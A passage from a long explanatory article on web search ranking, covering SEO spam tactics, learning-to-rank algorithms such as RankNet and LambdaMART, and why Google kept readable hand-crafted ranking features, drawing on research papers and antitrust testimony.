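As search engines relied more on the reputation of whole sites, a place on a trusted site became worth money. Google's Q* score depends mostly on the site, so a poor page on a trusted site starts with an advantage. Spammers had long bought expired domains for their old links. They could also rent a section of an active site or hack into the site. *GEOHunter* (2026) cites several studies of promotional text that spammers injected into reputable Chinese websites.

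Such pages usually make money through affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a visitor clicks through and buys something. Fortune (2024) described "SEO parasites" that exploited legitimate websites for this purpose. Google banned the practice in 2024 under the name "site reputation abuse."

The ban is hard to apply because newspapers and magazines have long published product reviews. A ranker has to distinguish a magazine that tests vacuum cleaners from one that lets an outsider publish reviews under its name without testing the products, and their pages can look much the same.

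### Clicks

Click features measure which results users choose and how long they stay. A site owner can fake them by paying people or running software to search for a query, click on the site's result and stay on the page. Google avoids simply predicting clicks because clicks are "easily manipulated" and a poor proxy for what users want, according to notes of a call with Nayak that the U.S. Department of Justice has published.

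Outsiders can't easily tell how well bought clicks improve a site's Google ranking. Navboost's 13-month window and its separate counts by location and device should make this tactic more expensive. A buyer would have to imitate ordinary users in the right places for a long time, or target a query so rare that a few clicks make a difference. Clickbait is cheaper because it attracts clicks from real people.

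### Did Google get worse?

By the early 2020s many people were complaining that search results had filled up with junk. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, tested this on product reviews, where affiliate links give site owners a strong reason to game the ranking. They wrote 7,392 queries like "best headphones" and collected the top 20 results for each from Google (through a privacy service called Startpage), Bing and DuckDuckGo. They ran the queries in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023.

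For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that uses BM25 on a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages. They also manually categorized the sites that appeared most often.

| | Google | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Frequent sites that were spam | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |
| Frequent sites that were review farms | 16% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
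| Frequent sites with real product tests | 2% | 3% | 5% | 0% |

Only 2.35% of pages in the whole collection had affiliate links. On average, pages near the top of the commercial results had more of these links than pages further down, and their text was longer, simpler and more repetitive. The researchers couldn't use these averages, which covered thousands of pages, to predict where a particular page would rank.

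ChatNoir returned the least spam, even though its BM25 ranker is much easier to game than Google's. One explanation is that nobody writes pages to suit ChatNoir. But reviews of any kind also made up less of its results (39%, against 54% for Google), so some of the difference in spam may come from its smaller collection or weaker ranking.

Google released eleven substantial ranking updates during the study. Spam sites often disappeared from the results within two weeks of an update, and two updates in August and September 2022 removed several entirely. Pages with many affiliate links then gradually returned until the next update. Over the year, Google's results improved somewhat on affiliate spam, and Bing's improved a great deal, though they started out worse. The pages' vocabulary became more repetitive on all the engines, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of declining text quality.

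The study shows a year of gains and losses in one kind of commercial search, not a steady decline in Google's results. Affiliate links are only a rough sign of low quality, since good reviewers use them too. The categories were also hard to apply. The two researchers who sorted the sites disagreed in seven cases about whether a site was a magazine or a review farm. Magazines were the most common newcomers among the top sites, which suggests that adding a cheap review section to a respected magazine was profitable.

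Websites have kept trying to game rankings since then, and language models now write many of the pages. In 2024 Google adopted a policy against mass-producing pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or machines write them. *SlopShape* (2026) links this wording to the difficulty of detecting AI text. A trained classifier recognized unedited AI posts almost perfectly, but detection from word choice became unreliable after the posts were reworded.

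Google released another spam update on August 18, 2026. *Google Answers Why Spam Updates Need To Happen* (Montti, 2026) reported how Google's John Mueller explained why such updates were still necessary when automated systems were working all the time. *User First Intelligence* (2026), a study of search measurements, recorded an automated link network appearing in early September, less than three weeks after that update ended. Google began its next spam update on September 24.

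### SEO that improved pages

Some SEO makes pages better. In the Penguin announcement, Cutts praised site owners who made their pages faster and easier to use, and who used the words ordinary people search for instead of industry jargon. When phones became popular, Google told website developers that it would rank mobile-friendly sites higher in searches from phones. It also gave them a tool for improving loading times.

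To score well on mobile-friendliness, a site owner who cared only about rankings still had to give visitors a page they could read on a phone. The easiest way to score well on loading speed is to make the page load quickly, which visitors want anyway. A link farm, however, raises PageRank without changing anything a visitor sees on the target page. The detectors for the useful features measured a benefit to visitors directly, while links and word counts were only evidence of one.

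A useful feature measures only part of a page's quality. A content farm can load quickly, for example. Bevendorff and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 80% of web pages use some search engine optimization. They also cite a study of medical websites in which users saw less expertise in the more optimized pages. The study doesn't prove that optimization made the pages worse, since sites with less expertise may have needed it more.

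### Which features lasted?

Google kept using the words on the page even though they were the easiest feature to fake. Meta tags disappeared, but in 2025 Kim still named words as one of Google's three fundamental signals, together with links and clicks. Spammers had attacked all three for years. Google kept them because they carry information that it can't easily get elsewhere, and it combined them with other features, such as site quality, that make them less profitable to fake.

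The cost of faking a signal still matters, but it changes over time. Link farms were prohibitively expensive a few years before 2005, but became common when domain names and web hosting got cheap. PageRank lasted in a form that made faking expensive again, because a spammer can buy a thousand domains more easily than a link from a site that Google trusts. Nayak said that Google drops a signal when a better one replaces it, when it performs poorly, or when changes in the internet make it less effective. Google doesn't publish a list of the signals it has dropped, so nobody outside the company can check whether signals that were expensive to fake lasted longer.

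The price of text has fallen the most. When articles cost 50 cents each, content farms were a big enough problem that Google set up a new team. A language model can now write an article for much less. Kim said in 2025 that people complained about page quality more than anything else, and that AI was making it worse.

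## How do learned rankers work, and what did they gain?

An engineer setting three weights can try ten values for each and check all 1,000 combinations. With 200 weights, there are 10^200 combinations. Changing one weight at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the best value for each weight depends on the others. A learning algorithm changes all the weights together, in whichever direction reduces its errors on pages people have already rated.

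Learning gained very little when the ranker had only a few features. Manning and Nayak describe a 2004 experiment that compared Lemur, a search engine with a hand-designed formula, with a learned ranker that used six word statistics. The two did about equally well on ordinary searches. For home-page searches, Lemur put the right page in the top ten for 52% of queries, and the learned ranker did for 58%. The researcher then added features for incoming links and the depth of the page's address, and the learned ranker's success rate rose to 78%. Most of the gain came from the new features, but learning made them easy to add, since nobody had to work out by hand how much address depth should count.

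### Pages, pairs and lists

To train a ranker, a search company collects queries, several pages for each query, and a grade for each page from human raters. Yahoo's grades ran from 0 for "bad" to 4 for "perfect" (Chapelle and Chang, 2011, *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview*). Software turns each query-page pair into a list of feature values. A learning algorithm then looks for a function that turns those values into a good score, and researchers have defined "good" in three ways.

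Pointwise methods predict each page's grade. This is simple, but it can favor a ranker that puts pages in the wrong order. Suppose two pages have grades of 3 and 2. A ranker that predicts 2.4 and 2.6 has much smaller errors than one that predicts 9 and 8, but only the second ranker gets the order right.

Pairwise methods take two pages for the same query and penalize the ranker unless the better page scores higher by a wide enough margin. Listwise methods assess the scores of all the query's pages at once, for example with a smoothed version of the measure the company uses to evaluate its results.

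### RankNet

RankNet is a pairwise method that Microsoft developed for its search engine in 2004. Like the Bradley-Terry model, it turns the gap between two scores into a probability, here that page B should rank above page A:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(s_A − s_B))

The cost compares P with a target probability T:

cost = −T · ln P − (1 − T) · ln(1 − P)

If the raters graded B higher, T is 1 and the second term disappears. Substituting the formula for P leaves:

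cost = ln(1 + exp(s_A − s_B))

The loss is close to zero when B scores far above the other page, and it grows steadily as B's score falls below the other's. At a tie it is 0.69, so training still pushes the two scores apart. The strength of this push is the slope of the loss, which equals 1 − P, the probability that the ranker gave to the wrong order.

In the laptop example, page A scored 6.9 and page B scored 6.6. If a rater prefers B, then P is 0.43, the loss is 0.85 and the push is 0.574. Each weight changes by the product of the push, the difference between the pages' values for that feature, and a learning rate, set to 1 here to make the effect visible.

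| | Word match | Links | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| B's value minus A's | +0.1 | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| Change in weight | +0.06 | −0.29 | +0.40 |
| New weight | 5.06 | 2.71 | 1.40 |

A now scores 6.77 and B scores 6.90. The engineer in the earlier example reversed the same two pages by doubling the freshness weight, whereas the algorithm made smaller changes to all three weights. In practice, learning rates are typically between 0.001 and 0.00001 (Burges 2010, *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*), so a single pair hardly changes the weights. The final values are a compromise among a huge number of pairs.

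RankNet used a small neural network instead of a weighted sum, so the effect of one feature could depend on the values of others. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, trained and tested it on 17,004 queries with 569 features. RankNet replaced a system called The Flying Dutchman, which could learn only weighted sums and needed several days on a cluster of computers. RankNet took a couple of hours on one machine and produced better results, according to Microsoft Research's *RankNet*, a retrospective on the project.

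### LambdaRank and LambdaMART

RankNet treats all pairs alike, but users mostly look at the top of the list. Suppose a list has only two relevant pages, in 1st and 15th place. Thirteen irrelevant pages rank above the second one, so there are 13 pairwise errors. Moving the relevant pages to 4th and 10th place reduces the errors to 11, which would be an improvement by RankNet's measure, although the user has lost the good result at the top. The example follows one of Burges's diagrams.

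Microsoft judged its results by a measure called NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which gives more credit to good pages near the top. Each page contributes:

(2^grade − 1) / log₂(1 + position)

A page with a grade of 4 contributes 15 to a list's total in first place, 9.5 in second and 4.3 in tenth. NDCG is that total divided by the highest total any ordering could achieve. In the example above, where each relevant page has a grade of 1, NDCG falls from 0.77 to 0.44.

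An algorithm can't easily train on NDCG directly, because the measure depends on the scores only through the order of the pages. A small change in a score usually leaves the order alone, so NDCG stays the same and the algorithm can't tell whether the change was in a good direction. Burges, Ragno and Le, in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (2006), found a way around this, called LambdaRank. Training needs only the pushes and not the cost itself, so they kept RankNet's push and multiplied it by the amount that NDCG would change if the two pages swapped places:

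push = (1 − P) · |change in NDCG|

Swapping the results in first and second place changes NDCG about 31 times as much as swapping results with the same two grades in ninth and tenth. LambdaRank therefore works mostly on the top of the list. Nobody had proved that this method maximizes NDCG, so Microsoft's researchers checked by experiment. They moved a trained model's weights slightly in random directions to see whether NDCG rose. If it falls in all of 459 directions, they can be 99% confident that no more than 1% of directions would improve it.

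LambdaMART uses the same pushes to build decision trees. A tree sorts pages by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the word match is above 0.6, and adds a fixed amount to the score of every page that reaches the same end point. Training goes in rounds:

1. Calculate the push on every page under the current scores.
2. Build a tree that groups together pages with similar pushes.
3. Add a small multiple of the tree's output to the scores, and start again.

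The final score is the sum of all the trees. Trees can use some features that a weighted sum can't. For example, the number of words in the query is the same for every page, so in a weighted sum it adds the same amount to every page's score and never changes their order. A tree can split on query length first and then treat links differently for short and long queries. Because each tree is fitted to all the queries together, LambdaMART can make the results for some queries worse if the average improves. Bing was still using boosted trees a decade after the RankNet paper.

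### Beyond PageRank

In *Beyond PageRank* (2006), Richardson, Prakash and Brill used RankNet to estimate a page's general quality, independent of any query, as PageRank was meant to do. They had about 500,000 ratings of results for 28,000 queries sent to Microsoft's MSN search engine. Because each rating was for a particular query, they gave each page the highest grade it had received for any query.

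They then measured how often a ranker agreed with the raters about which of two pages was better. Random guessing would score 50%. PageRank, which they calculated on 5 billion pages, scored 56.7%, and the learned ranker scored 67.4%.

| Feature group | Accuracy on its own | Loss when removed from the full model |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank | 56.7% | 0.2 points |
| Averages over the whole domain | 59.0% | 0.1 points |
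| Anchor text and incoming links | 59.1% | 0.5 points |
| Visits by users of the MSN toolbar | 60.8% | 0.8 points |
| Eight simple properties of the page | 63.9% | 5.4 points |

The eight page properties included the number of words in the body and the frequency of the most common word. They beat PageRank easily. Removing PageRank, anchor text and the domain averages together lowered the score by only 0.6 points, so the other features contained most of the information about quality that links provided.

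PageRank's list of top pages was also full of software downloads, such as Apple's QuickTime player, because many sites had a button linking to them. The learned ranker put more shops and banks near the top. Richardson and colleagues explained that links reflect the interests of people who make websites, while visits reflect the interests of people who use them.

They also argued that a learned ranker would be harder to game. A spammer who wants a high PageRank only has to get more links, but a spammer facing many features has to fake several of them, perhaps without knowing what they are. If spammers ruin a feature, retraining will reduce its weight or drop it.

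This was an argument, not an experimental result. Retraining reduces a feature's weight only if enough of the spam appears in the new training data with low ratings. The data in this experiment came mostly from pages that a search engine had already ranked highly and that were better than the average page. The most useful group of features consisted entirely of things a site owner can change in a few minutes.

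### The Yahoo challenge

By 2010 researchers had published about a hundred papers on learning to rank, many of them tested on collections with too few queries to tell a real improvement from luck. Yahoo released a much larger dataset from its own search engine, with 36,251 queries, 883,000 pages and 700 features, and offered $30,000 in prizes. More than a thousand teams registered, and 363 entered the main contest.

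Yahoo scored the entries by expected reciprocal rank (ERR), which assumes a user who reads down the list and stops at the first satisfying page. A page graded 4 satisfies the user 94% of the time, and a page graded 2 only 19% of the time. The score is 1 if the user stops at the first result, 1/2 if they stop at the second, and so on. ERR is the average of these scores, weighted by how likely the user is to stop at each result.

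| Ranker | ERR |
|---|---|
| A single hand-designed formula for text matching | 0.4285 |
| Learned weighted sum of the features | 0.4368 |
| Ordinary boosted trees, trained pointwise | 0.4620 |
| Fifth-placed entry | 0.4662 |
| Winning entry | 0.4686 |

The winner, from Microsoft, combined 12 models, eight of them LambdaMART. It beat the runner-up by 0.0008. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. But the leading teams made different mistakes. Choosing the best of the top ten entries for each query would have scored 0.497, though this is possible only with hindsight.

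Among the baselines in the table, a learned weighted sum of hundreds of features was only slightly better than one good formula for matching text, capturing 21% of the winner's gain over that formula. Ordinary boosted trees captured 84%. So most of the improvement came from letting features have nonlinear effects and interact, and very little came from the special ranking methods that the hundred papers had mostly been about. Chapelle and Chang suggested that the choice of loss function matters a lot for a simple model, because it determines which errors the model makes, but matters much less for a model flexible enough to fit the grades well.

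### Google's staff search

Google employees find internal documents with a search engine called Moma, which more than 130,000 people use each week. Saltonstall and Herrmann (2021), in *How to provide better search results with AI ranking*, wrote that the team used to tune "literally hundreds of individual weights and factors" by hand. New subjects were slow to rank well because someone had to adjust the formula, test it and release it. The team even had to update synonyms manually so that "Covid" and "Coronavirus" would find the same pages.

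In 2018 the team switched to a learned ranker. It trains continuously on the previous four weeks of search logs, treating clicked results as good and every other result as bad. The team can release a new version every day. When the pandemic sent employees home in 2020, the ranker adapted to the new search patterns automatically. A small team now runs the system without human raters. In a survey, four out of five employees said that information on Covid-19 and remote work was easy to find, but the article gives no figure from before the switch.

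Moma shows how much labor a learned ranker can save when few people try to game the ranking. An employee who writes a guide to ordering a monitor earns nothing from extra visits, so clicks are fairly reliable evidence, apart from the usual bias toward results that appear first. Google couldn't simply use its public search technology for this job because that technology is designed for public documents, heavy traffic and "more active content owners." On the public web those owners include spammers, and Google has been much more cautious about training on clicks there.

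### Who made the features?

People designed the features in all of these systems. Yahoo's list included BM25, PageRank, a page's distance from known good or bad pages, click rates and the age of the page. Some features were outputs of other learned models, such as a spam classifier, but a person had still decided that spam was worth detecting. Yahoo considered the features so valuable that it kept their names secret and published only their numeric values.

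Manning and Nayak said in 2017 that learned rankers now easily beat hand-designed formulas, partly because the rankers used those formulas as features. Machine learning was good at weighting features but worse at inventing useful transformations, such as the logarithm of a word count.

But a ranker built from readable features can still be hard to read. In a weighted sum, an engineer can look up the weight given to links. LambdaMART has no single weight for links, because their effect depends on which questions come earlier in each tree. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models*, point out that the best tree rankers often contain thousands of large trees, which nobody can follow by eye.

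### Rankers that read the text

Neural rankers can work without the list of features. They turn each word of the query and the page into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training adjusts these numbers along with the rest of the network. Words that play similar roles end up with similar numbers, so a search for "omelet" can find a page about frittatas that never uses the word "omelet".

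*Neural Ranking Models with Weak Supervision* (2017) trained such networks on BM25's rankings instead of human ratings. The best ones, which learned their own embeddings, beat BM25 on both test collections. A version that received ready-made features did much worse. According to the paper, this is because such features keep a network from discovering patterns that the features' designers hadn't thought of.

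*Are Neural Rankers Still Outperformed by Gradient Boosted Decision Trees?* (Qin, Yan and colleagues, 2021) found that LambdaMART, a tree-based ranker, still clearly beat recent neural rankers when both had only a table of numerical features. Several papers had missed this because they compared their networks with a weaker version of LambdaMART. The neural rankers did worse partly because features such as click counts range from zero to millions, which networks, unlike trees, handle poorly. Taking logarithms of the features helped, and with a larger network and some other changes the researchers matched LambdaMART's performance.

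This suggests that the main advantage of neural rankers is their ability to read text. But nobody chose the features inside them, so an engineer can't pick out the one that spammers have started to exploit from a list and lower its weight. This doesn't show whether neural rankers are also easier to fool.

### Learned curves that people can edit

Zhuang and colleagues, who worked at Google, tried a compromise called a generalized additive model. It learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results:

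score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Google's hand-designed sum of logarithms also has this form, but its curves are fixed. Here, a small neural network learns the shape of each curve from rated pages. Because each curve depends on only one feature, a person can plot it and see exactly what that feature contributes.

The researchers then replaced each curve with a few straight segments, defined by a handful of points. Suppose the curve for a hotel's number of reviews adds nothing to the score at 0 reviews, 0.8 at 10, 1.5 at 100 and 2.6 at 1,000. If hotels start buying reviews by the thousand, an engineer can lower the last point to 1.5. Reviews beyond the first hundred then add nothing, a hotel with 50 reviews still gets 1.1, and the curves for price and distance don't change. But training fitted those curves alongside the old review curve, so the engineer would still need to retest the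 whole ranker.

The model can also adjust to the situation and stay readable. A second set of small networks uses facts such as the user's region to set a weight for each curve. On data from the Chrome Web Store, where Google distributes browser extensions, this raised NDCG for the top five results from 34.9 to 39.9, on a scale of 0 to 100. Google's "query deserves freshness" model worked similarly for a single feature.

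The compromise costs some accuracy. Zhuang and colleagues and Qin and colleagues used the same test data from Microsoft and Yahoo, so their results can be put side by side:

| Ranker | Microsoft data (NDCG, top five) | Yahoo data (NDCG, top five) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weighted sum | 33.5 | 67.4 |
| Additive model, straight segments | 41.9 | 71.3 |
| Additive model, full curves | 43.3 | 71.3 |
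| Ordinary neural network | 45.4 | 72.3 |
| LambdaMART | 49.7 | 74.2 |

Zhuang and colleagues compared their model with the neural network, which makes its shortfall look small, at about two points on the Microsoft data. Their model trailed LambdaMART by more than six points on the same data and by about three on the Yahoo data. Replacing fixed weights with curves still closed about 60% of the gap between the weighted sum and LambdaMART on both datasets.

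The cost function mattered here, as Chapelle and Chang's explanation would predict for a simpler model. Training the additive model to predict grades instead of rankings cut its score on the Microsoft data from 43.3 to 33.6. It also made the height of a feature's curve a poor guide to the feature's importance, whereas features with taller curves tended to matter more to the results in the version trained to rank.

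An additive model can't learn that one feature should count only in combination with another unless someone designs a feature for that combination. Zhuang and colleagues proposed allowing a limited number of interactions between pairs of features, which would probably recover some accuracy while keeping the model fairly readable. They also fed the outputs of the curves into an ordinary neural network. The combined model scored 46.3 on the Microsoft data, better than the network alone, but an engineer could no longer break its output down into a sum of contributions from each feature.

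## Why did Google keep hand-crafted features?

In 2008 Google had a learned ranker that worked about as well as its hand-tuned formula, but kept using the formula. Peter Norvig, the company's director of research, told this to the computer scientist Anand Rajaraman, who blogged about it. *Machines versus humans at Google* (Linden, 2008) quotes the post at length.

Rajaraman was surprised, because ranking looked like an ideal problem for machine learning. Google had a manageable set of about 200 signals and plenty of training data from its users and raters. On Google's own quality measures, the best learned model matched the formula and sometimes beat it. Google ran the model in parallel with the formula, according to KDnuggets' *New Poll* (2008), which asked readers whether anyone could ever fully trust a machine learning algorithm.

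Norvig suggested two reasons. The first was hubris, since the engineers who wrote the formula believed they could do better than a learned model. The second was that the search team thought a learned model was more likely than its own formula to make catastrophic errors on queries very different from the model's training data.

An invented example shows how such an error could happen. Suppose a ranker learns from rated results for common queries. On those queries, a page without clicks is usually one that many users have seen and skipped, and many of these pages are spam stuffed with the query's words. So the ranker learns to favor pages with fewer matching words when they have no clicks. On a query that nobody has typed before, no page has any clicks, so the ranker applies this rule to all of them and puts the least relevant pages first. A formula in which a better word match always raises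 the score can't produce this error.

Average quality scores can hide such errors. Suppose a new ranker improves 999 of every 1,000 queries by one point on Google's 100-point scale and worsens the other by 80 points. The average still rises by about 0.92 points, and a test of 15,000 queries would include only about 15 of these failures. Google received many millions of new queries a day, so even errors this rare would have reached thousands of people.

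Still, Rajaraman's post is a secondhand account of a worry, and it gives no example of the learned model failing. Norvig listed hubris ahead of that worry, and Microsoft was already using learned rankers in its own search engine.

### Where deep learning came in

Google kept to its hand-crafted approach for another seven years, until it began using deep learning in ranking in 2015. Nayak called the approach a "deeply philosophical position" in his testimony (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24*, 2023). He said that things "reliably" went wrong and that engineers wanted to be able to work out which part of the system had caused a failure.

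Most of the new models work late in the ranking process, after Google's core signals have cut tens of thousands of matching pages to several hundred. The readable features therefore determine which pages those models can rank.

RankBrain, launched in 2015, is a neural network that estimates how relevant a page is to a query from the text of both. It uses embeddings, so if it has learned that a page suits one query, it will also score that page highly for a similar query that uses a synonym. Nayak said it improved search more than any other single launch he could remember.

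RankBrain took too much computing power to run on hundreds of pages, so Google used it to adjust the scores of only the top 20 or 30, as Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Google also had to retrain it regularly to cover recent events. RankBrain ignored word order, so it treated "dog bites man" much like "man bites dog."

RankEmbed turns the query and each page into lists of numbers and compares them with a dot product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. Real lists have a hundred or more numbers, but in an example with two, if the query is (0.8, 0.6), a page at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and a page at (1, 0) scores 0.8. This method is very fast because a search engine can compute the pages' numbers before anyone types a query, so Google also uses RankEmbed at the first stage to find a few relevant pages that the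 word index missed.

Google later rebuilt RankEmbed around BERT, a language model its researchers published in 2018. Nayak testified in 2023 that the new version particularly helped with rare queries. But in 2025 he said that RankEmbed can perform poorly on rare queries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes on his interview. Both statements could be true if the new version handled rare queries better than the old one did, but still not as well as common queries.

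DeepRank, which Google introduced in 2019, also uses BERT. Unlike RankBrain, BERT interprets each word in its context. In "the animal didn't cross the road because it was tired," "it" refers to the animal, but if you change "tired" to "too wide," "it" refers to the road. Nayak gave the example of the query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy." Google used to return a page about filling prescriptions. With DeepRank, it returned one about whether a friend or relative could pick up a patient's prescription. He called DeepRank the largest improvement since RankBrain.

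DeepRank cost more to train than RankBrain. It could learn language and common sense, but according to an internal newsletter, it had nowhere near enough capacity to learn all the facts about the world that influence users' preferences. It also couldn't replace Navboost's record of users' choices.

In a 2019 presentation, Google's engineers said they were not turning ranking over entirely to deep learning and gave this reason: "Still a black box, various protections to limit model." When a government lawyer asked about the slide, Nayak said handing everything over to such a system would be "risky" because ranking would become "very hard to control." He also said he would be "hard-pressed" to state exactly what DeepRank had learned about the world.

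Running a model late in the process limits the harm it can do. If RankBrain makes a mistake, it can move the 30th page to the top, but it can't bring in a page that the earlier stages rejected. Google also ran the model late because running it on more pages would have cost too much. The arrangement alone therefore doesn't show how much Google distrusted its models, and Google allowed another model, RankEmbed, to add pages of its own.

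### Knowing what to fix

Kim gave the most direct explanation in a 2025 interview. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes, almost all of Google's signals apart from RankBrain and DeepRank were hand-crafted so that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix."

Norvig's reason was how often a ranker fails, while Kim's is how easily engineers can repair it. A readable ranker that fails more often could still be the better choice if its failures are much easier to fix. Google's engineers can use the debugging window to find the feature that put a bad page ahead, then change that feature's curve or add a new feature that counts against such pages.

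A neural ranker has no such feature to find. Engineers can add examples of the failure to the training data and retrain the model, but they can't easily tell whether it learned what they intended or how else it changed.

Kim said that after public criticism, Google had used this kind of control to adjust how its signals handled unusual cases. Nayak described one embarrassing failure, in which the top result for "did the Holocaust occur" reportedly came from a Holocaust denier. Google changed its ranking to put reliable pages first. Nayak pointed out that varied results suit a search for "Michael Jordan" but not a question about whether the Holocaust happened.

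Google also puts learned detectors inside systems that people designed. If a query suggests that the user is suicidal, Google shows a box with a helpline. Kim said engineers had done "tons of work" on the curves and thresholds for this. The box shouldn't appear for a name like "Suicide Girls." In 2022 Google began detecting these queries with MUM, a language model with a thousand times as many parameters as BERT, and doubled the number it caught in seven languages. People still decided that the box should exist and what it should contain.

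Kim said that Microsoft, unlike Google, builds very complex systems with machine learning. When something goes wrong in those systems, Kim said, it is hard to find the problem or fix it, and deep learning has made this worse. Kim considered this difference a big advantage for Google. Nayak was more cautious. He had heard that Microsoft used a lot of machine learning, but he had never worked there and could only guess at the details. Google led Bing in Google's own rater tests, which is consistent with Kim's view. But Google also had far more users and click data, so the tests don't show that readable features caused the lead.

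Google has tried to get the benefits of both approaches by breaking DeepRank's output into readable parts. Kim mentioned a system called eDeepRank that attempts this, but didn't know much about how it works. Nayak said engineers found they could break DeepRank's signals into ones that resembled the traditional signals, and that combining the two sets improved the results.

How much this breakdown helps engineers fix problems depends on how much of the score it explains. Suppose DeepRank adds 2 points to a page's score, and engineers can attribute 1.2 of them to the page's topic and 0.5 to its quality. They can check those two parts, but if the problem is in the remaining 0.3, the breakdown doesn't help them find it. Neither Kim nor Nayak gave a figure for the unexplained part.

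### How convincing is the argument?

Kim and Nayak both had reasons to praise hand-crafted features. Nayak was testifying for Google against the charge that it had maintained its lead illegally, so crediting the company's engineers helped its defense. Kim spoke to Google's lawyers and their expert witness while the court was deciding what data Google should have to share. It suited Google to describe its signals as difficult to build and easy to copy.

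However, Google's engineers held the same view before the government sued in 2020. In 2008, Norvig described it and Singhal praised the ranker's simplicity. The 2019 slide was for colleagues, not a judge. So the engineers probably meant what they said, though they could have been wrong.

The best test would be to expose a readable ranker and an opaque one to the same spammers, then measure how much damage each suffers and how long the repairs take. Nobody has published such an experiment. Google's history gives mixed evidence. Its engineers could see that content farms ranked well because their pages had the right words and enough links. But about three years passed between the start of the page quality team and the launch of Panda. Besides finding the feature at fault, the engineers needed a new one that distinguished good pages from bad ones.

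The fear that Norvig described looks less justified now than in 2008. Nayak testified that the newer language models helped most with rare and complex queries, which are the most likely to differ from the training data. These models can use the text itself even when a query has no clicks. The gains are averages, so they don't rule out an occasional disaster, but they make it hard to argue that hand-crafted features are generally safer on unfamiliar queries. Kim's argument about repairs doesn't depend on whether they are safer.

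That argument also doesn't require engineers to set everything by hand. At Google, Zhuang and colleagues tested additive models with learned curves that a person could still read and edit. To make a repair, engineers need a part they can identify and change, and it matters less whether a person or an algorithm set its original value.

Google has accepted less readable signals when the gain was large enough. RankBrain and DeepRank were both opaque, but they were its two biggest improvements in years. In January 2025, Nayak said that Google was rethinking "from the ground-up" how it finds pages, ranks them and displays the results, with language models in a bigger role, although their computing time was a concern. Most of Google's signals were still hand-crafted when Kim spoke a few weeks later, but a few opaque signals could affect the final order more than dozens of readable ones.

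### Why readable features need secrecy

A feature that engineers can easily understand is also easy for a spammer to exploit, if the spammer learns its definition. On the invented curve for visit length, one minute was worth 0.95 and two minutes almost 1. A spammer who knows this curve and pays people to click on a result will tell them to stay for one minute, because a second minute would double the paid time and add less than 0.05. A spammer who doesn't know the curve has to guess, or run slow experiments while other sites and Google's own updates are also changing the rankings.

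Google therefore tells outsiders very little. Internal slides that the U.S. Department of Justice released as a trial exhibit told employees not to discuss the use of clicks in search "except on a need-to-know basis." The slides also called Google's public position on the subject "debatable."

Some features need little secrecy. Google could announce that it would favor mobile-friendly pages because site owners who chased that feature also helped their visitors. The original PageRank formula was public too. A spammer who knows how TrustRank works still has to get a link from a site that Google trusts, although knowing which sites those are would help. Secrecy matters most for features that are easy to fake and only loosely connected to what visitors want.

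Such secrets sometimes leak. In January 2023 someone published source code from Yandex, Russia's largest search engine, that listed more than a thousand of its ranking features. Internal Google documents leaked in 2024. Kim said they named some components of the ranking system but didn't include the curves and thresholds. Even a name can help a spammer, since it shows which measurements are worth experimenting with.

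### Copying a ranker from its records

Kim thought search records would reveal more than the leaked documents. If Google had to share its queries, results and clicks, competitors could work out the main groups of signals behind the final score. Kim said the site quality score, Q*, would be especially easy to reconstruct because it mostly stays the same across queries.

You could compare two health websites across thousands of queries, keeping only the cases where their pages match the query equally well and get similar numbers of clicks. If the first site's page still usually ranks higher, its Q* is probably higher. With enough of these comparisons, you could rank most large websites by Q* without seeing the formula.

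Nayak argued that a competitor could use distillation, which means training a new model to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. The competitor wouldn't need to separate the signals. A few hundred queries and their results would be enough to approximate certain signals, he said, and Google had trained RankEmbed on a sample from a single month of searches.

A spammer with a good copy of Google's ranker could write a thousand versions of a page, score them all in private and publish the best one. The copy would have errors, so some pages that scored well on it would fail on Google. Distillation, which trains a copy to imitate a ranker, needs only the ranker's inputs and outputs, so opaque rankers are vulnerable too. Readable features add another risk, because a spammer can use their definitions as soon as they leak.

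Kim and Nayak made these claims while Google was resisting orders to share data, which gave them a reason to make copying sound easy. Neither described an actual attempt to copy.

### Orders to share data

In September 2025 the judge in the US case, Amit Mehta, ordered Google to share parts of its search index and its click and query data with some competitors, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. Google appealed. In January 2026 it asked Mehta to postpone the sharing until the appeal was over, because it could never recover disclosed trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026).

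Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, supported the request with an affidavit. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quoted much of it. Google would have to disclose when it first saw each page in its index, when it last crawled it, whether the page was meant for phones or computers, and its spam score. It would also have to share the user data behind RankEmbed and behind Glue, a system like Navboost for the parts of the results page that aren't ordinary links. The Glue data covers 13 months and includes the results Google showed and their order.

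"Fighting spam depends on obscurity," Reid wrote. Spammers who had Google's spam scores could buy or hack the websites that Google considered least suspicious. The scores wouldn't reveal how Google calculates them, but with enough examples, spammers could try to build a copy of the detector.

This would require a leak, since the order gives the data only to approved competitors. A technical committee is to set up privacy protections, according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*. Reid considered a leak realistic because the data is so valuable. Mehta denied Google's request for a stay on May 7, 2026, but Google can ask again. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reported that the sharing was still months away and that Mehta wrote that nobody yet had "any concrete point of reference" for the harm it might do.

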